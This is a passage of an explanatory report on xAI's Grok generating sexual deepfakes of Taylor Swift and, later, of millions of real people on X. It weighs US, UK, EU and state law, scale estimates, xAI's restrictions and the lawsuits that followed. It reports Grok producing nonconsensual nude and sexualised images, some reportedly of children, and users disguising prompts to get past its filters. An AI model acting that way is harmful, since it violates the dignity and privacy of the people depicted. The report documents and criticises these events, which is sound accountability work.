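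On children, the letter cited the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act and state laws on age checks for adult material. The federal act mainly covers collecting personal data from children under 13, so it is an awkward basis for a complaint about nudity, and the state laws seem a more natural fit. The preselected birth year might still matter under the federal act, because a default adult age helps a company avoid learning that a user is a child. The Sexual Violence Prevention Association, another signatory, pointed out that Apple's App Store rated the Grok app suitable from age 12 and that Apple's rules prohibit overtly sexual material. SVPA (2025) did not report a response from Apple.

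The last claim was that xAI may have violated people's right of publicity, which lets them control the commercial use of their name or likeness. This may be the strongest claim for a celebrity like Swift, since her likeness has obvious commercial value and xAI was charging for the tool when Weatherbed tested it. xAI would presumably reply that the user chose to depict her. People who aren't famous might find it harder to show that a company profited from their particular likeness.

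The groups also warned that if xAI offered Spicy for photos that users uploaded, this would "unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". They based their concern partly on Musk's record of removing moderation safeguards in the name of free speech. Uploads would greatly increase the number of potential victims, because users could target people the model couldn't depict from a name alone, such as a neighbour or classmate.

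It is unclear whether any of the 145 offices replied. The signatories publicised the request over the following week, and neither the association's post of 18 August nor EPIC's (2025) of 20 August mentions a reply, although a reply within a week would have been very fast. Authorities did investigate Grok in 2026, but that followed a later wave of images.

### The law in the UK

Two further rules were relevant in the UK, where Weatherbed ran her test. The first, in force since late July 2025, required platforms that show explicit images to verify users' ages with methods that are "technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair", according to BBC News. Typing in a year of birth only declares an age, and it is hard to see how that could meet the standard.

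Ofcom, the UK media regulator, told BBC News that the law covers sites and apps with generative AI tools that can make pornographic material. It said it was working to ensure that platforms put safeguards in place, especially for children. This supports the view that Grok Imagine had to check ages properly if its output counted as pornographic. But Ofcom was speaking generally and did not announce an investigation of xAI or accuse the company of breaking the law.

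The second rule would have covered making a clip, but it was not yet in force in August 2025. Generating a pornographic deepfake was then illegal in the UK if it depicted a child or was used for revenge porn. Parliament had passed an amendment to make it a crime to generate or request any nonconsensual pornographic deepfake. Baroness Owen had proposed it in the House of Lords, and McGlynn had helped draft it. Owen called the Swift clips "a clear example" of why the government must not delay. The Ministry of Justice replied that it had legislated to ban the creation of such images "as quickly as possible".

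This offence fills the largest gap in the Take It Down Act, because it applies to a clip that never leaves the user's phone. But it targets the user, and Spicy makes the user's responsibility less clear. A court might have to decide whether typing a harmless prompt and tapping "Spicy" counts as requesting a nude picture of Swift, as typing an explicit request plainly does.

### The DEFIANCE Act and Minnesota's ban

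The DEFIANCE Act, which the US Senate passed on 13 January 2026, would let victims sue over the making of a deepfake. The Take It Down Act gives them no such right and leaves enforcement to prosecutors and the FTC. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks where members of Congress stand, summarises the bill's terms. A person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it, requested and received it, or kept it intending to share it. The defendant must have known, or recklessly ignored, that the person did not consent, and labelling the image as fake would be no defence.

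Victims could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. They could instead claim their actual losses plus the defendant's profits. They would have ten years to sue after discovering the image, or after turning 18 if that came later, and could use a pseudonym.

Under these terms Swift could sue a subscriber over a private clip, if she ever learned of it. It is much less certain whether she could sue xAI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a policy group that supports the bill, praises it for targeting the people who make and spread deepfakes and leaving platforms alone. Senator Cynthia Lummis objected to an earlier version in 2024 because she feared it would expose even well-meaning platforms to a flood of lawsuits. Neither was discussing a company whose own model generates the deepfake, and a court would have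 to decide whether such a company had "knowingly" made it.

The House had not voted on the bill by 2 December 2026. Paris Hilton, who has said that more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, went to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026). The campaign group Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't act before Congress adjourns.

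Minnesota has gone further by banning the tools. ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026) describes its law as the first state law to ban this technology on websites and apps. The law was due to take effect on 1 August 2026, according to MPR News' *Elon Musk's company sues Minnesota over new law to bar manipulated images* (2026), and xAI challenged it in federal court that week. Schwartz's *Musk's x.AI sues Minnesota over 'nudification' ban* (2026), in The Week, reports possible fines of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, which helps to explain the challenge. A popular tool could therefore quickly incur enormous penalties, whereas the Take It Down Act penalises a platform only for failing to handle removal requests properly.

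### Silence from Swift and xAI

BBC News contacted Swift's representatives and xAI about the clips in August 2025, but its article includes no reply from either. X had not commented when Ars Technica published its story. It is unclear whether Swift or xAI has addressed the clips since.

The August coverage does not mention a lawsuit over the clips. We can infer little from Swift's silence about what she thought of them or whether her lawyers contacted xAI privately. The Take It Down Act gave her no right to sue, and a right-of-publicity claim under state law would have brought the clips more attention.

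## Grok's sexual images of real people after August 2025

Four months after the Swift clips, Grok was making sexual images of real people on a much larger scale. In late December 2025, X users began asking it to undress people in ordinary photographs, and they usually needed no trick to get the result.

### The undressing wave

Grok has a public account on X that replies when someone mentions it in a post. On 29 December, X gave users a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. A user could reply to a stranger's picture and ask Grok to remove the clothes or replace them with a bikini, and the account would post the result publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson's New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), reported that interest surged on 31 December, when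 Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. From that day to 8 January, the account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

Weatherbed had typed Swift's name, and Grok had generated a new picture. She did not ask for nudity in her prompt, and the clips appeared only in her own app. In the winter, people supplied real photographs, asked explicitly for what they wanted, and got the results in public threads, often under the victim's own post. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* found that 95 percent of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts.

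Editing real photos also put anyone who had posted a selfie at risk. Consumer groups had warned about this in August 2025, when the app did not offer Spicy for uploaded photos. The December feature was an editing tool separate from the Spicy preset, so xAI had not technically lifted that restriction, though the difference would have mattered little to the women in the photos.

A filter for famous names would have caught Weatherbed's prompt but done little to stop Grok from undressing people in photos. xAI needed a filter that blocked requests to undress anyone in a photo, and it evidently had no reliable one, since AI Forensics found that simple requests were enough.

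### How many images, and of whom

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that researches online hate and disinformation, both estimated the scale.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok made in that time | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
| Images analysed | Random sample of 20,000 | 525,000 posted from 1 to 7 January |
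| What counted | People of any age or sex in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | Women in images that an AI model classified as sexual |
| Estimate | 65 percent, or about 3 million | At least 41 percent, or about 1.8 million |

The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The center also used AI to sort its sample and classified 12,995 of the images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

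The estimates are compatible because the center included men and children and used a broad definition, while the Times counted only women and described its own figure as conservative. Musk had sued the center in 2023 over earlier research on X, and a court had dismissed the case, with an appeal pending. Readers who suspect the center of bias against Musk can rely on the lower figure, which is still very large. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues.

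Neither figure is a count of NCII, though. The center did not look at the prompts or the original photos, so it could not tell how many images were edits, how many originals were already revealing, or who had consented. Many of the images showed people in bikinis, and such images may fall outside the Take It Down Act.

The center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to a total of 23,338. With so few cases, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reported this as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This overstates the finding because the number is an estimate rather than a minimum, and the center's definition included children in swimwear.

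Swift was among the public figures the center identified in sexualised images, along with Selena Gomez, Billie Eilish and Kamala Harris. The Independent did not describe the images of Swift or say how many there were, and a picture of her in a swimsuit would have counted as sexualised. Public figures appeared in only 6 percent of the images in AI Forensics' sample, and a third of those people were politicians.

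### The restrictions of January 2026

X first responded by warning users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", according to a spokesperson's statement quoted by TechSpot. Musk initially laughed at the images, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

On 8 or 9 January, depending on the source, X limited the Grok account's image generation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. But paying users could still undress people in images, and AI Forensics complained that X had "monetized the restriction" instead of removing the capability. Verified users made 22 percent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.

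X went further on 14 January, announcing that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing for any user, paying or not, anywhere. Grok would also stop generating pictures of real people in bikinis and similar clothing in places where such images are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

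The restrictions on the account did not apply to Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual content in private. PBS also reported that the stand-alone Grok Imagine app, which Weatherbed had tested, was still generating explicit images. X had dealt with the public posts but left the weakness behind the Swift clips largely unfixed.

Early retests gave mixed results. A reporter at The Verge uploaded photos of himself and found that Grok would still undress men in the app, on the website and through the chatbot on X. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reported that the website did not require an account. The reporter had consented to the use of his own photos, but xAI had little way of knowing whose they were.

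Reuters ran two rounds of spot checks and got sexualised images less often in the second. It could not tell whether xAI had changed something or the drop was due to chance. Reuters did not ask for full nudity and did not get any, so its checks can't show whether Grok would still have made clips like those of Swift. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every one of the same or nearly identical requests.

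### What NBC News and WIRED found

In April 2026, NBC News reviewed a month of posts on X and found dozens of AI-generated sexualised images of real people, made with Grok despite the January promises. X's safety team responded that it prohibited users from generating "nonconsensual explicit deepfakes" and from using its tools to undress real people.

WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026), published in the week SpaceX went public, describes images and videos that WIRED found on Grok's website in June. Users had made them with Grok Imagine, and anyone could view them. Some showed celebrities fully nude or performing sex acts. The material also included at least one politician, whom InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) identifies as the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some of the images and videos were stylised,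 and others looked photorealistic.

xAI and X did not answer questions about the material, but it soon disappeared from Grok.com, and X took down linked posts for breaking its rules, according to IBTimes UK. xAI could evidently remove such images quickly once a journalist had pointed them out.

WIRED's findings are the best evidence on whether xAI had fixed the August weakness, because they involve the same tool and the same kind of victim. Ten months later, Grok Imagine could still produce nude images of famous women, some of them more explicit than the Swift clips. The filters may have improved somewhat. InternetUA reports that users were disguising their requests to get past them, which Weatherbed had not needed to do. Neither NBC News nor WIRED measured how often Grok refused, so their checks can't show how much harder it had become to make such images.

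The public gallery also makes it easier to call Grok a covered platform under the Take It Down Act, because the website shows users' creations to everyone instead of only giving each clip to the person who requested it.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Regulators opened cases quickly but have been slow to finish them. Ofcom began investigating X on 12 January and three days later called X's new restrictions "a welcome development". In February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The investigation therefore covers Grok on X but not the company behind the separate Grok app.

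On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse. It had found that accounts without an age check could reach some pornography on X, and X had fixed this. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, with another update due before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

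The European Commission is investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle still treated the case as unresolved on 3 December, the same week an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect. She asked whether Europe needed more rules or should enforce the ones it had. The Commission's case is a fair test of that question, because the new ban will also depend on enforcement.

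In June, Canada's privacy commissioner published preliminary findings that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in proper safeguards from the start. The commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked. No final decision appears to have been published. California has been investigating since January, with no public outcome so far.

On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon filed the first lawsuits by US states over Grok's sexual images, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). They are suing SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp, which now contains X, xAI and Grok. *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (Chen, 2026) reports that the lawsuits rely on consumer protection law. Much of the consumer groups' request of August 2025 also relied on consumer protection law. The states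 accuse the company of misleading people about Grok's safety and promoting Spicy without proper safeguards.

Private plaintiffs are suing too. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January over deepfakes of her. There is no public report of a judgment, and in June WIRED still found material depicting her. Three teenagers in Tennessee have also sued, alleging that abusers used school yearbook and homecoming photos.

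SpaceX told prospective investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) attributes the whole sum to claims about Grok, but InternetUA, drawing on WIRED, says that only some of the claims involve it. InternetUA's narrower account is safer to rely on. Such a provision is an estimate of what claims may cost, not an admission of liability.

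### Is Grok a "neutral tool"?

xAI has also gone to court as a plaintiff. In July 2026 it sued a man who had used Grok to generate sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. xAI's complaint calls Grok a "neutral tool", which puts the blame on the person using it.

The argument has some merit when a user uploads a photo and asks Grok to remove the clothes, because that user is acting knowingly and deserves blame. But a company can share responsibility for foreseeable misuse, especially when its rivals refuse the same request.

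The argument that the tool is neutral is much weaker for the Swift clips, because xAI's own preset added nudity that Weatherbed's text never described.

X made a related argument in November, after the state lawsuits, saying that people who made illegal material had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and that it had tightened Grok Imagine's protections earlier in the year. The first claim may be accurate for some offenders, but it is a poor description of January, when plain requests were enough, and of Weatherbed's test.

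X also called for the prosecution of such users. xAI sends reports of AI-made child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such tips. But according to Harrison Dupré, the center has said that more than 90 percent of these reports lack the information needed to be useful.

### The Spicy preset at the end of 2026

It is unclear exactly what the Spicy preset does now. Virginia and Oregon allege that it lets a user turn an existing photo of a person into a sexual or nude image or video. If they are right, xAI has since dropped its August 2025 restriction on uploads. X said in its November statement that Grok Imagine's protections are meant to block explicit images of any real person.

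These claims can both be true, because the states may be describing how the preset worked earlier in the year, and a filter meant to refuse requests can still fail. WIRED did the last detailed public check of Grok Imagine's output in June. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Weatherbed's test since X said it had tightened the protections.
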